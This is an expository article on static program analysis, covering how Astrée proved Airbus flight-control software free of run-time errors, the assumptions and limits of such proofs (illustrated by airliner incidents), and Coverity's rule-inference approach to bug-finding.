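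X'<sup>2</sup> − 1.5X'X + 0.7X<sup>2</sup> = 0.7 (X<sup>2</sup> − 1.5XY + 0.7Y<sup>2</sup>)

Without input, then, every pass reduces q to exactly 70 percent of its previous value. The square root of q behaves like a distance from the origin, and each pass multiplies this distance by √0.7, or about 0.837. An input t moves the new point sideways by t, which adds at most 1 to the distance. Together this gives

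new distance ≤ 0.837 × old distance + 1

If the old distance is at most 1 / (1 − 0.837), or about 6.12, the new distance is too. Squaring 6.12 gives about 37.5, so the constraint

X<sup>2</sup> − 1.5XY + 0.7Y<sup>2</sup> ≤ 37.5

is an invariant. It holds at the start, when both variables are 0, and every pass preserves it.

The ellipse gives a bound on X. For a given X, q is smallest when Y = 1.5X / 1.4, where it equals about 0.196X<sup>2</sup>. Since q is at most 37.5, X<sup>2</sup> is at most about 191, and X lies between −13.8 and 13.8. The worst possible sequence of inputs drives X to about 9.3, so the bound is about 50 percent too high. It is still low enough to prove that X never exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

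Blanchet and colleagues prove the same result for any filter of the form X' = aX − bY + t with 0 < b < 1 and a<sup>2</sup> < 4b, and add an allowance for rounding. They found the general form of the invariant by hand from typical examples. Astrée then reads a and b from the code and finds a suitable limit for q by widening with thresholds, even in filters that nobody has inspected. It passes the resulting bound on X to the interval domain, which checks for overflow.

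Real filters often combine several recent inputs whose effects partly cancel out. One of the examples from École Normale Supérieure uses the coefficients 1.5 and 0.7 again, but adds 0.5 times the current input, subtracts 0.7 times the previous one and adds 0.4 times the one before that. The inputs lie between 0 and 350. If we treat the three terms as a single unknown t of up to 315, the ellipse gives a bound of about 4,350, whereas Astrée proves a bound of 1,327.05. Bertrane and colleagues explain that the filter domain gains precision on such code by keeping the exact contribution of the last few inputs and using the cruder estimate only for the rest.

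They also doubt that a tool could have discovered this domain automatically. A polygon can enclose an ellipse, but choosing its sides is almost as hard as finding the ellipse. The filter domain depended on people recognising control theory in the code.

### What it took to prove one program

The main program that Blanchet and colleagues analysed in 2003 had 132,000 lines of C, or 75,000 after preprocessing. It had about 10,000 global and static variables, or more than 21,000 counting each array cell separately. Refining their initial analyser reduced the number of false alarms from 1,200 to 11, and to only 3 on some versions of the program. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes and used 550 megabytes of memory on an ordinary PC.

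The invariant for the main loop, written out as text, filled more than 4.5 megabytes. It contained about 82,000 separate facts:

| Kind of fact | Number |
|---|---|
| Ranges of Boolean variables | 6,900 |
| Ranges of other variables | 9,600 |
| Relations between a variable and the clock | 25,400 |
| Octagon bounds on a sum x + y | 19,100 |
| Octagon bounds on a difference x − y | 19,200 |
| Decision trees | 100 |
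| Ellipses | 1,900 |

These facts contained more than 16,000 different floating-point constants. At most 550 of them appeared in the program itself, so the analyser had to compute the rest.

Other tools of the time, some of which handled programs of similar size, saved work by discarding most of the program before checking it. A tool checking that a program frees each block of memory only once, for example, might follow just the operations that allocate and free memory. Blanchet and colleagues could not do this because their analysis had to cover the whole program to avoid false alarms. Whether an addition overflows depends on the sizes of the numbers, and in a control program these depend on feedback loops that run through many components.

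Although the 82,000 facts cover all the code, Blanchet and colleagues expected some to be superfluous to the proof but could not easily tell which, and most of the octagons had turned out to be useless. The facts give a variable's range but do not indicate whether it stands for an airspeed or a rudder angle. Astrée's designers had no access to the engineers' diagrams, because the rules for critical software keep design and verification apart. They had to understand the kinds of computation that recur in control software, but they did not need to know what each computation was for.

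### From the A340 to a cargo spacecraft

The last false alarms soon disappeared. École Normale Supérieure reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved the 132,000-line primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 free of run-time errors. The analysis ran in 1 hour 20 minutes without human help. From January 2004 its designers extended Astrée to the software of the A380, which was still in development. Airbus was using it on that software by the end of the year, a few months before the aircraft's first flight on 27 April 2005.

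Bertrane and colleagues say the first family of programs took three years of work, including the development of Astrée itself. The second family was more complex but took about a year, because many of the domains could be reused. Across both families, each analysis took between 2 and 53 hours and produced no false alarms.

From 2006 to 2008 the designers applied Astrée to the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a European cargo spacecraft that docked with the International Space Station. They analysed software for the unit that monitored the spacecraft and put it into a safe state if something went wrong. The software represents orientations by quaternions, groups of four numbers, and Astrée needed a new domain for them. Astrée then analysed a C version of the software, 14,000 lines generated from a model, in less than an hour with no false alarms. The software that flew was written in Ada,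 so the result shows that Astrée could handle this kind of code but does not verify the flight software.

### Airbus engineers remove 467 alarms

The preceding results come from the people who built Astrée. In *Astrée: from Research to Industry* (2007), Delmas and Souyris, two Airbus engineers, report on its use on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each analysis took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. The engineers had to investigate all of them, because one alarm can hide another. If a program computes 1/X twice in a row and X may be 0, Astrée reports only the first division, since it assumes that the run stops there if X is 0.

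They looked for places where the range of a variable suddenly became much larger. One was a piece of code called SYNC, which smooths the switch from one signal to another over several ticks. An input between about −5,000 and 6,700 came out of one copy of SYNC with a range of −1 million to 1.4 million. After a second copy, it had the full range of a floating-point number.

The cause was that Astrée widened too often. Blanchet and colleagues had seen a similar effect with two variables that each depend on the other. Widening raises the first to its next threshold, which pushes the second past its own. Widening then raises the second, which pushes the first higher again, and both climb to infinity although a finite bound exists. No setting in Astrée could prevent this in SYNC, so Airbus sent a small example to the developers, who added an option to widen less often. With the new option, the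 number of alarms fell to 327.

Many of the remaining alarms came from a function that interpolates between values in a table. It finds the table entries on either side of an input and divides by their difference. Suppose the entries are 0, 10 and 30. The lower neighbour is 0 or 10 and the upper is 10 or 30, so interval arithmetic gives a difference between 0 and 30, which includes 0, although the real differences are 10 and 20. The engineers inserted a directive for trace partitioning, which makes Astrée analyse each position in the table separately. This removed the alarms in the function and many others that depended on its results, leaving 11.

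At least two of the 11 alarms were genuine. In one case, the program divided 460,800 by the sum of two hardware inputs. It first checked that both inputs were at least 25, but they were declared volatile, which in C means that their values can change at any moment, so both could drop to 0 between the check and the division. Souyris and Delmas describe the other case in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*. The program stored 3,090,427,953 in a signed 32-bit integer, which is too small for it. The C standard leaves the result up to the compiler, and most compilers handle it, but the engineers counted the alarm as genuine and suggested a small correction to the code.

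The engineers eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero. A more precise analysis can remove only false alarms. Removing a real one without switching off the check requires changing the program or justifying a narrower assumption about its inputs.

The same engineers also tried a program at the edge of the family, which converts data between formats and does little arithmetic. Astrée raised few false alarms on it. One concerned a table of 8,192 cells that held real data only up to about cell 1,118. Astrée calculated that the program might read as far as cell 1,458. Trace partitioning let Astrée calculate the exact limit, but the alarm remained until Astrée's developers improved the exchange of information between the octagon and interval domains.

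Delmas and Souyris conclude that engineers who are not specialists in static analysis can reach zero false alarms, because they only need to give the analyser hints rather than supply the invariants. But they add that any change to a program may make the analysis too imprecise again, and the supplier must then be ready to adapt the tool. They expected such a tool to require a one-to-one relationship between customer and supplier.

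*Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) reports that by 2015 Airbus was using Astrée on programs of up to 650,000 lines in the most critical category of aircraft software. The analysis did not yet count towards certification, but Airbus planned to have the tool formally qualified so that it could replace some of the manual reviews.

### Programs with several threads

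Astrée originally handled only programs that do one thing at a time. Other aircraft software, such as the programs behind cockpit displays, consists of several threads, which take turns on the processor and share the same variables. The operating system can interrupt one thread at almost any point to run another, so the number of possible orders is enormous. Here is a simple case in which `d` starts at 5:

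```c
if (d != 0) x = 100 / d;    /* thread A */

d = 0;                      /* thread B */
```

Thread A is safe on its own. But if thread B runs between A's test and A's division, the program divides by zero.

AstréeA, an extension of Astrée, finds such errors without listing every possible order. It first analyses each thread alone and records which values the thread may write to shared variables. In the example, it records that B may write 0 to `d`. It then analyses each thread again, allowing every read of a shared variable to return any value that another thread may have written there. This time it prints an alarm at the division. The second round may reveal new writes, so AstréeA repeats the process until nothing new appears, using widening to ensure that it stops.

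Treating too many thread execution orders as possible causes false alarms. AstréeA's developers reduced the number of orders considered by taking into account locks and thread priorities. On these aircraft systems, a thread runs only when all higher-priority threads are waiting. Miné explains in *AstréeA* that users can switch off this assumption to analyze other systems, but the analysis is then less precise. AstréeA kept Astrée's octagon domain but not its ellipse domain, because the new programs did not contain the same kind of filters.

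The aim was again zero false alarms, according to the project summary in ANR's *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, published by the French national research agency, which helped to pay for the work. Miné and Delmas report how far it got:

| Program | Lines | Alarms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit application with 15 threads | 2.1 million | 1,095 | 24 hours |
| Similar application for another aircraft, earlier version | 1.9 million | 8,573 | 154 hours |
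| The same application, later version | 2.2 million | 10,735 | 160 hours |
| Part of a maintenance application | 32,000 | 865 | 50 minutes |
| Part of a display and communication platform | 33,000 | 932 | 35 hours |

Early analyses of the first program produced more than 12,000 alarms. Researchers cut this to 1,095 by designing new abstract domains and inserting about 2,300 directives. Roughly 800 of the remaining alarms are in the 100,000 lines written by hand, though the program also contains 2 million lines of generated code.

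The second application has the same overall structure as the first and shares about a fifth of its hand-written code. Airbus engineers analysed it with the same tool and adapted the directives from the first study, but they got eight to ten times as many alarms, and the analysis took more than six times as long. Miné and Delmas attribute the difference to the greater effort that had gone into specialising the tool for the first program.

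For software of this kind, which is less critical than flight control, they accept a more modest goal of one alarm per 500 lines of hand-written code and one per 10,000 lines of generated code. They describe this goal as almost reached, but their best result works out to about one alarm per 125 lines of hand-written code and one per 5,000 lines of generated code. Certification requires someone to show that each alarm is false, often by reading the code, so the remaining gap means a lot of manual work.

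### Astrée as a commercial product

The German company AbsInt has developed and sold Astrée since December 2009. In *Fast and sound static analysis*, AbsInt reports that the product now accepts C++ as well as C, and that Bosch's steering division replaced its older tools with Astrée and a companion program in a 2018 pilot project. In *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications*, Kästner (2025) lists data races and deadlocks, which arise only between threads, among the errors that Astrée detects. In a data race, threads access the same variable without coordination and at least one of them changes it. In a deadlock, threads wait for each other forever.

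Astrée is now also available to customers without Airbus's close relationship with its developers. *Building Scalable Safety Solutions for Embedded Systems* (Kästner, Mosman and Stewart, 2025) presents a package from the American company New Eagle that includes Astrée and covers all of New Eagle's electronic control units under one licence. This account comes from companies that sell the tool, so it is better evidence of where Astrée is offered than of its precision there. The Airbus studies of 2015 give a more concrete idea of what to expect on unfamiliar code, since even a closely related program produced thousands of alarms.

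## What a proof of no run-time errors assumes and leaves out

When Astrée finishes without an alarm, it has proved that no run of the program commits any of the errors it checks for, provided that several conditions hold. The inputs must stay within the ranges the user entered, the program must run no longer than the stated time, and any code Astrée could not read must behave like the model that replaced it. The compiler and processor must also work correctly, and Astrée itself must have no bug that affects the result. Any of these conditions can fail, and even if they all hold, a program free of run-time errors can still behave incorrectly.

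### Why every alarm has to go

One alarm can hide another, as with the repeated division by `X`. Delmas and Souyris give another example, in which the variable `i` lies between 0 and 10:

```c
int t[4];      /* four cells, numbered 0 to 3 */
int x = 1;
int y;
t[i] = 0;
y = 1 / x;
```

Astrée prints an alarm at the fourth line, because `i` may exceed 3, but none at the fifth. But if `i` is too large, the fourth line writes a 0 outside the array, possibly where the program keeps `x`, in which case the fifth line divides by zero. Such a write might even overwrite the program's own instructions, so Astrée treats it as ending the run and continues the analysis only for `i` between 0 and 3.

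Astrée guarantees that the first run-time error in any run happens at a point where it has printed an alarm. If it prints no alarms, no run can have a run-time error. But if an alarm marks a real error, the analysis does not cover what a run does after that error.

When a more precise analysis cannot remove a false alarm, Airbus engineers must prove by hand that the error is impossible in the program's real environment. The Ariane engineers had relied on this kind of argument about horizontal velocity, but it stopped being true when the rocket changed.

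### Inputs and stand-ins for missing code

Astrée assumes, without checking, that inputs stay within their given ranges and that the program runs for at most ten hours. The time limit matters because a signed 32-bit counter that goes up by 1 every 10 milliseconds overflows after about 248 days. Astrée could correctly prove such a program safe for ten hours, but somebody would still have to restart the computer before the counter overflowed.

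Delmas and Souyris also had to prepare the code of their control program, because Astrée analyses C and some functions were in assembly language. They rewrote some of these functions in C and removed others. If a removed function changes a variable that the rest of the program uses, the analysis misses the change.

The analysis used short models in place of library functions. The model of the sine function ignores its argument and returns an unknown number between −1 and 1. This is a sound over-approximation as long as the real function stays within those bounds. If rounding in the library produced a result slightly above 1, the proof would not cover it.

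A mistaken assumption about inputs can also make an analyser miss whole parts of a program. Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné (2024), in *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers*, describe this problem in Mopsa, an open-source analyser designed to be sound. When they analysed `fmt`, a command-line program, on the assumption that users start it without arguments, Mopsa reached only 76 percent of the main function. It treated the rest as unreachable, so it could not report alarms there. When they allowed any number of arguments of any length, it reached the whole function. Mopsa now measures this coverage so that users can notice such mistakes.

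### The compiler and the processor

Astrée analyzes C source code, but the aircraft runs machine code compiled from it, so the proof carries over only if the compiler translates the program correctly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) fed randomly generated programs to widely used compilers and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Some of these bugs made a compiler produce wrong code without any warning.

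The proof also assumes that memory keeps what the program stores in it. In the five-line dial example, the divisor `d` is always −1 or 1. When `d` is 1, a flip of its lowest bit just before the division changes it to 0, and the program divides by zero even though the proof is correct.

High-energy particles from space can flip bits, causing what are called single-event upsets. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how aircraft builders deal with them. Airliners typically use memory that corrects flipped bits, but this does not protect the processor's registers and cache. The main defence is redundancy. For example, three channels can perform the same calculation and vote on the result, so two correct channels outvote a corrupted one.

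Software can also guard against corrupted data. The A380 landing-gear software that Daniels worked on kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that it could detect a damaged copy and restore it from another.

Static analysis handles this kind of protection badly. Under the rules of C, two copies that the program has set equal stay equal until it changes one of them. A precise analyser will therefore treat the repair code as unreachable, and an optimising compiler may delete it for the same reason. Programmers can prevent this by declaring the copies volatile, but the analyser must then assume that their values can change at any time, and it loses precision.

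### The A320 software change of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds. It probably happened while one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) was handing over to another. The US investigators' record, reproduced in the independent database NTSB Reports (2025), lists an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries.

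Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". About 6,000 jets might be affected, according to *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025). Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. The US order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), covers 2,007 American aircraft, about 550 of which might need the change.

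The remedy was to go back to earlier software. AeroMorning, citing Airbus's notice to airlines, reports that one type of ELAC was vulnerable when running software version L104 but not earlier versions. So the effect of a flipped bit depended on the program as well as the hardware. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked protections such as triple copies.

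Investigators have not confirmed the radiation explanation. In July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reissued its order as *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still lists the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. If Airbus is right, the hardware assumption failed in this incident. A proof about L104's source code would not have covered that failure, because such a proof assumes that stored data stays intact. Neither the directive nor the investigators' record mentions static analysis, so the incident is not evidence for or against any particular tool.

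### Qantas Flight 72

A 2008 accident shows that a program can do harm without a run-time error. On 7 October, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight-control computers twice pushed the nose down. The first command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

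The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to bad sensor data combined with a weakness in the software. The computers needed the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Three sensor units each supplied a value, and the computers normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed too much from the other values, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then had to take in a current one.

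During the flight, one unit began sending brief, wildly wrong values. Two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, so the second was present just when the computers needed a current value. They accepted it and responded as if the aircraft were flying at a dangerously high angle.

Even a complete and correct proof of no run-time errors would not have prevented the aircraft's dive. Comparing numbers, averaging them and sending a command to the elevators are all legal operations in any programming language. The assumption about sensor inputs could also have held, since an analyser that allows each sensor to return any value in its range at every tick already covers spikes within that range.

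The program violated a different requirement, that a single faulty unit must not cause a dangerous command. An analyser cannot extract this rule from the code. Someone would have to define which commands are dangerous in which conditions, and probably also supply a model of how the aircraft responds.

The ATSB found that Airbus's safety assessment had listed a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. Airbus's engineers had identified only one way for it to happen, with two units wrong at the same time, and had put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. The 1.2-second rule was a fix for another weakness, found in a test flight in December 1991. Airbus told the investigators that testing every combination of inputs was not practical. No other known case led to a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Airbus then changed how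 the computers monitored and filtered five kinds of sensor data, and the ATSB reports that all of the airline's A330s had the interim version by November 2009.

The flight-control system dates from 1991 and 1992, about a decade before work on Astrée began. *Challenges in control/command software analysis* (Cousot, 2009) nevertheless uses the accident as an opening example. The talk quotes an early explanation, that a software error let the sensor unit use data from a failed accelerometer. But according to the final report, a software bug in the unit was unlikely, and investigators could not determine what triggered the spikes.

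### Soundiness

Astrée's designers could aim for soundness partly because flight-control programs avoid the most difficult features of C. Analysers for ordinary software rarely have that advantage. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* that every realistic whole-program analyser they knew of deliberately made some unsound choices. They proposed the word "soundy" for an analyser that treats most of a language soundly but deliberately ignores certain features.

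Reflection in Java is a standard example. It lets a program choose code by name while it runs:

```java
String name = readSetting();
Class.forName(name).getMethod("start").invoke(null);
```

The second line finds the class with the given name and calls its `start` method. If the analyser has no information about `name`, a sound analysis must consider every class the program could load, which can cause so many false alarms that the result is useless. A soundy analyser may ignore the call, in which case it treats any code reached only this way as unreachable and prints no alarms there. JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code, and Java calls to C functions cause similar trouble.

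Unlike bug-finders such as Coverity, whose developers give up soundness wherever that makes the reports more useful, a soundy analyser still covers all runs that do not use the excluded features. Users may not know which features are excluded, so Livshits and colleagues asked researchers to state them openly.

By default, Mopsa assumes, for example, that a C function whose code is missing changes neither its parameters nor any global variables. If an analysis relies on such an assumption, Mopsa prints a special warning so that the user can check the assumption. It also lists the checks that succeeded. For `fmt`, it performed 21,368 checks and proved 18,616 safe, or 87 percent.

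### Faults in the analysers themselves

An analyser can have bugs like any other complicated program. A wrong transfer function or a mistake in how it interprets C can make it miss an error that, in theory, it must find. Cuoq, Monate and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Static Analyzers with Randomly Generated Programs*, tested Frama-C, an already fairly mature platform for analysing C programs. They found and fixed fifty bugs, although not all of them affected soundness.

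*Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2019) compared six mature analysers on tens of thousands of automatically generated programs. If two analysers disagree about whether a program is safe, at least one is unsound or imprecise. The comparison found such faults in most of the six. They are therefore common, but the results don't measure how often they would hide a real error in an industrial program, because the generated programs are designed to provoke mistakes.

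Monat and colleagues report soundness faults that outside users found in Mopsa. One was in the division rule of a domain that describes a variable by a set of whole numbers. To locate such faults, they run two configurations of Mopsa on the same program and use another tool to shrink the program while the results still conflict. Mopsa also has a simple self-check. An assignment that starts from a possible state and causes no run-time error must lead to a possible state, so Mopsa warns of a likely bug when the analysis concludes that there is none.

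### Verified analysers, second opinions and testing

The most thorough answer is to prove the analyser itself correct. Jourdan, Laporte and colleagues did this for Verasco, which checks C programs for run-time errors (*A Formally-Verified C Static Analyzer*, 2015). They used the proof checker Coq to show that Verasco never misses such an error under a precise definition of C. Verasco works with CompCert, a compiler with its own machine-checked proof of correctness, so the guarantee extends to the compiled code.

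Together, the two proofs replace trust in the analyser and the compiler with trust in Coq and the definition of C. They still depend on the assumptions about inputs and hardware. Verasco also excludes recursion and dynamic memory allocation, which rules out much ordinary software, although the Airbus control programs use neither.

Another option is to have a different tool confirm the result. Saan, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Correctness Witness Validation by Abstract Interpretation*, study witnesses, which are files in which an analyser records the invariants behind its verdict. They use this loop as an example:

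```c
int x = 40;
while (x != 0) x = x - 1;
```

An interval analysis with ordinary widening finds that `x` is at most 40 but loses the lower bound. Suppose a witness from another tool contains the candidate invariant that `x` lies in [0, 40]. Inside the loop `x` is not 0, so it lies in [1, 40], and subtracting 1 gives [0, 39]. This is within the candidate range, so the analyser confirms the invariant in one pass.

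The second tool checks the invariants in the witness rather than assuming they are true, so a false invariant would fail the check. In tests on multi-threaded programs, hand-written witnesses also reduced computing time by 7 to 47 percent. But a second tool does not help if both tools rely on the same wrong input range.

Aviation authorities rely on qualification, which requires less than a proof. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a company must qualify a tool if the tool's results replace a required check and nobody verifies those results separately. The company specifies which errors the tool must detect and in what environment, and supplies evidence, mostly from tests, that the tool detects them. Airbus was planning to qualify Astrée in 2015. Qualification makes a serious fault in the tool less likely but cannot rule one out.

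Testing the finished system is also still necessary, because tests on the real computer exercise the compiled code, the actual library functions and the hardware, all of which a source-code analysis assumes to be correct. Tests can also reveal bad behaviour that nobody has specified as a property, as Airbus's test flight did in 1991.

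## Coverity and the search for broken coding rules

For most software, nobody is willing to spend years fitting an analyser to the code, and the developers rarely need a proof. Coverity came out of Dawson Engler's research group at Stanford, which had the less demanding goal of finding as many violations of coding rules as possible in code that nobody had prepared for analysis.

### Following a lock through a function

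Here is a function that adds a user to a shared list. The lock keeps other threads away from the list in the meantime.

```c
int add_user(char *name) {
    lock(&users);
    struct user *u = malloc(sizeof *u);   /* ask for memory         */
    if (u == NULL)                        /* none was available     */
        return -1;
    u->name = name;
    insert(u);
    unlock(&users);
    return 0;
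}
```

To check that `add_user` always releases the lock, the tool walks along each path through the function and remembers only whether the lock is held:

| State | What the path does next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | calls `lock` | state becomes locked |
| Unlocked | calls `unlock` | alarm: released without being held |
| Locked | calls `unlock` | state becomes unlocked |
| Locked | calls `lock` | alarm: acquired twice |
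| Locked | leaves the function | alarm: never released |

The path starts unlocked, and the first call makes it locked. At the `if`, the checker follows both branches, each with its own copy of the state. If memory was available, the path reaches `unlock` and ends without an alarm. If not, the path returns −1 while still locked, and the checker prints an alarm. A tester would find this bug only by making the computer run out of memory at that moment.

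*How to find lots of bugs in real code*, a talk by Engler, Chelf and colleagues, shows the same mistake in a Linux disk driver. The driver switched off interrupts, requested memory and returned early without switching them back on. A checker that catches this mistake fits on one slide.

A function with 20 `if` statements in a row has more than a million paths, but the checker does not have to follow them all. It stops when it reaches a line in the same state as on an earlier visit, because continuing would only repeat earlier work. With two states, it continues from each line at most twice. Astrée, by contrast, tracks ranges for thousands of variables from line to line.

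Ignoring those values has a price:

```c
if (shared) lock(&l);
count = count + 1;
if (shared) unlock(&l);
```

This code is correct, because `shared` has the same value in both tests. A checker that doesn't track `shared` also follows an impossible path that locks and never unlocks, so it prints a false alarm. Bessey and colleagues recall that their research tool began to recognise some impossible paths only towards the end of the project.

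### What the tool skips

The developers let the tool ignore any construct that caused many false alarms or made the analysis complicated. It could skip assembly code, a whole function or a whole file. A sound analyser cannot do this without a model of the missing code. A bug-finder that skips a function may miss some bugs but can still report others.

Unsoundness let Coverity analyse unfamiliar code quickly, since the tool could get past whatever it did not understand. A Coverity engineer would arrive at a prospective customer's office, run the tool in the morning and present the bugs that afternoon, whereas Astrée's designers had spent years on one family of programs. This was a bigger gain than raw speed. Most customers ran Coverity overnight and wanted results within 12 hours, which according to Bessey and colleagues required at least 1,400 lines a minute, or about a million lines a night.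 Astrée had analysed the A340 program at roughly 1,650 lines a minute in 2003.

Engler and colleagues went further in their talk and called soundness "often a distraction". They argued that the first version of a check finds most of the bugs of its kind, and that the effort needed to catch the last few would find more bugs if put into a new check. This is persuasive for a company whose code has thousands of undiscovered bugs of many kinds, but much less so for Airbus.

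### Rules that nobody wrote down

Somebody has to know a rule before a tool can check it. Linux has many rules, most of them undocumented because they grew out of the work of hundreds or thousands of programmers. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues proposed getting the rules from the code itself. Their method starts from what they call beliefs, which are what the programmer who wrote a given line must or may have had in mind.

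A programmer who divides by `z` must believe that `z` is not zero. One who follows a pointer, a variable that holds a memory address, must believe that it is not null (the value that means "no address"). One who tests whether a pointer is null must believe that it might be. If two such beliefs conflict, the code contains a mistake, and the tool can detect it without determining which belief is right. One Linux driver tested whether `card` was null and, if so, would have crashed the system by fetching a number through `card` to include in an error message.

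The same idea works for security. An operating system must not directly follow an address supplied by an ordinary program, because the address may be malicious, and must use special copying routines instead. Engler and colleagues looked for addresses that the code passed to such a routine in one place and followed directly in another. They found 35 security holes in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems.

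Other beliefs are only possible. If a call to `a` comes before a call to `b`, the programmer may think that the two belong together, or it may be a coincidence. Here the tool first assumes that every candidate is a rule, then counts how often the code follows it, and ranks the violations by this score:

z = (e/n − p<sub>0</sub>) / √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)/n)

In the formula, n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number where the code follows it, and p<sub>0</sub> is an expected rate, which the researchers typically set to 0.9. The numerator is how far the observed rate is above the expected rate. The denominator is how much a rate measured in n places typically varies by chance.

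Suppose the code follows one rule in 999 of 1,000 places and another in 3 of 4. The first rule has a z of 0.099 / 0.0095, or about 10.4, and the second has a z of −0.15 / 0.15, or −1. The one violation of the first rule therefore goes to the top of the list, and the one violation of the second goes far down. Ranking by percentage would be misleading, because a coincidence seen once and never contradicted would score 100 percent and rank above the rule followed in 999 of 1,000 places, even though the coincidence has a z of only 0.33.

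The value of p<sub>0</sub>, the expected rate, is somewhat arbitrary. The talk's scores for seven cases in which a function probably frees memory are consistent with a p<sub>0</sub> of 0.5. The top entry, Linux's standard `kfree`, has 60 violations in 2,623 checks and a z of 48.87. Raising p<sub>0</sub> to 0.9 would lower that z to 13.2 but leave the order of the seven unchanged.

Engler and colleagues first treated every belief above a cut-off score as a rule. A low cut-off produced far too many false alarms, and a high one left nothing interesting. They got better results by ranking the alarms, reading from the top and stopping when too many were false.

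### Results on Linux and OpenBSD

| What the checker looked for | System | Bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or pointless tests for null pointers | Linux 2.4.7 | 205 | 40 |
| Directly following an untrusted pointer | Linux 2.4.1 | 12 | 16 |
| The same | OpenBSD 2.8 | 18 | 3 |
| Using a result without checking for failure | Linux 2.4.1 | 154 | 16 |
| The same | OpenBSD 2.8 | 41 | 21 |
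| Using memory after freeing it | Linux 2.4.1 | 23 | 11 |
| Doing `a` without the matching `b` | Linux 2.4.1 | 23 | 11 |

(The other five security holes were in an older version of Linux, for which the researchers had no count of false alarms.)

About 80 percent of the alarms in the table were real bugs. The share among all alarms was probably lower, since the researchers rarely read a list to the end. They were not Linux or OpenBSD developers and could have misjudged some cases, but they sent almost all the bugs to those systems' developers, and many led to fixes.

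The 154 unchecked failures in Linux are the best evidence that inference adds to a list of rules made by hand. In 102 of them, the researchers had not known about the function that could fail. Overall, the new checkers found ten to a hundred times as many instances of rules as the group had listed by hand.

The method still needs people to write templates, such as "`a` must be followed by `b`", which it fills with names from the code. For the pointer check, the researchers also had to list the special copying routines, 28 for Linux and 4 for OpenBSD.

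### Hard cases for inference

If nearly all programmers make the same mistake, the ranking flags the correct code instead. Suppose a function can fail, but 990 of its 1,000 callers never check its result. The true rule, "check the result", scores about −94. The opposite rule scores 9.5, and the ten callers that do check are flagged for violating it. Engler and colleagues accept this risk on the grounds that "Programmers are usually right".

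Looking for contradictions can reveal errors even when most of the code is wrong. Linux programmers had copied one faulty piece of code, which used a pointer and then tested whether it was null, into twenty places. Every copy contradicted itself, so the checker could catch all of them. In another case, a function signalled failure in an unusual way, and one of its callers tested for null instead, which could never detect the failure. The checker was not designed for this type of error, but that one odd test led the researchers to it. The method cannot find a mistake that everyone makes consistently if nothing in the code contradicts it.

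Legitimate exceptions are another problem. Some functions exist only to acquire a lock for their caller, so they never release it. Engler and colleagues handle these by computing a second z from the paths within each function. A function that releases the lock on 9 of its 10 paths scores 0, while a wrapper whose only path never releases it scores −3 and is ranked at the bottom. The second z would not help with a function that usually releases the lock but deliberately keeps it in one case.

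Counting doesn't work for a rule that applies in only two places. If the code follows it once and breaks it once, z is −1.9. A rule with one violation needs at least 11 uses for z to be above zero.

For rare functions the tool needs other evidence. Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, in *From Uncertainty to Belief* (2006), tried to infer which functions hand out a resource, such as an open file, and which take it back. Their example is a fragment that calls `fopen`, `fread` and `fclose` on the same file. Each function either transfers responsibility for the file or doesn't, so there are eight possible combinations. The method gives each combination a score for every piece of evidence and multiplies the scores. The correct combination, in which `fopen` hands out the file and `fclose` takes it back, gets

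0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.151

The 0.9 reflects that this combination makes the fragment free of bugs, and the other numbers represent how common each role is. After scaling the values for all eight combinations to add up to 1, this one has a probability of 48 percent. The second most likely combination, in which no function transfers anything, has 28 percent.

One code fragment is therefore weak evidence, but the method can add other evidence, such as a function name that contains "alloc". On five large codebases, it was right 80 to 90 percent of the time, and its accuracy was often nearly perfect for functions called as few as five times. It also found missing and incorrect rules in the specification used by Coverity's commercial product.

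### Code the tool never sees

Much of the work of turning the researchers' tool into a product went into getting hold of the code, although they had expected the remaining difficulties to be mostly commercial. Bessey and colleagues sum up the problem as "No Check = No Bug", meaning that a tool finds no bugs in a file it has not read.

Large programs consist of thousands of files, and only the build system, which turns them into a finished program, determines which ones belong and how to compile them. Coverity first recorded the commands that the build printed and ran them again with its own tool in place of the compiler. One customer's build printed directory names in an unexpected format, and Coverity's script misread one. A routine clean-up command then ran at the top level of the file system and deleted everything on the machine. The company later switched to watching the build as it ran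 and intercepting each request it made to the operating system.

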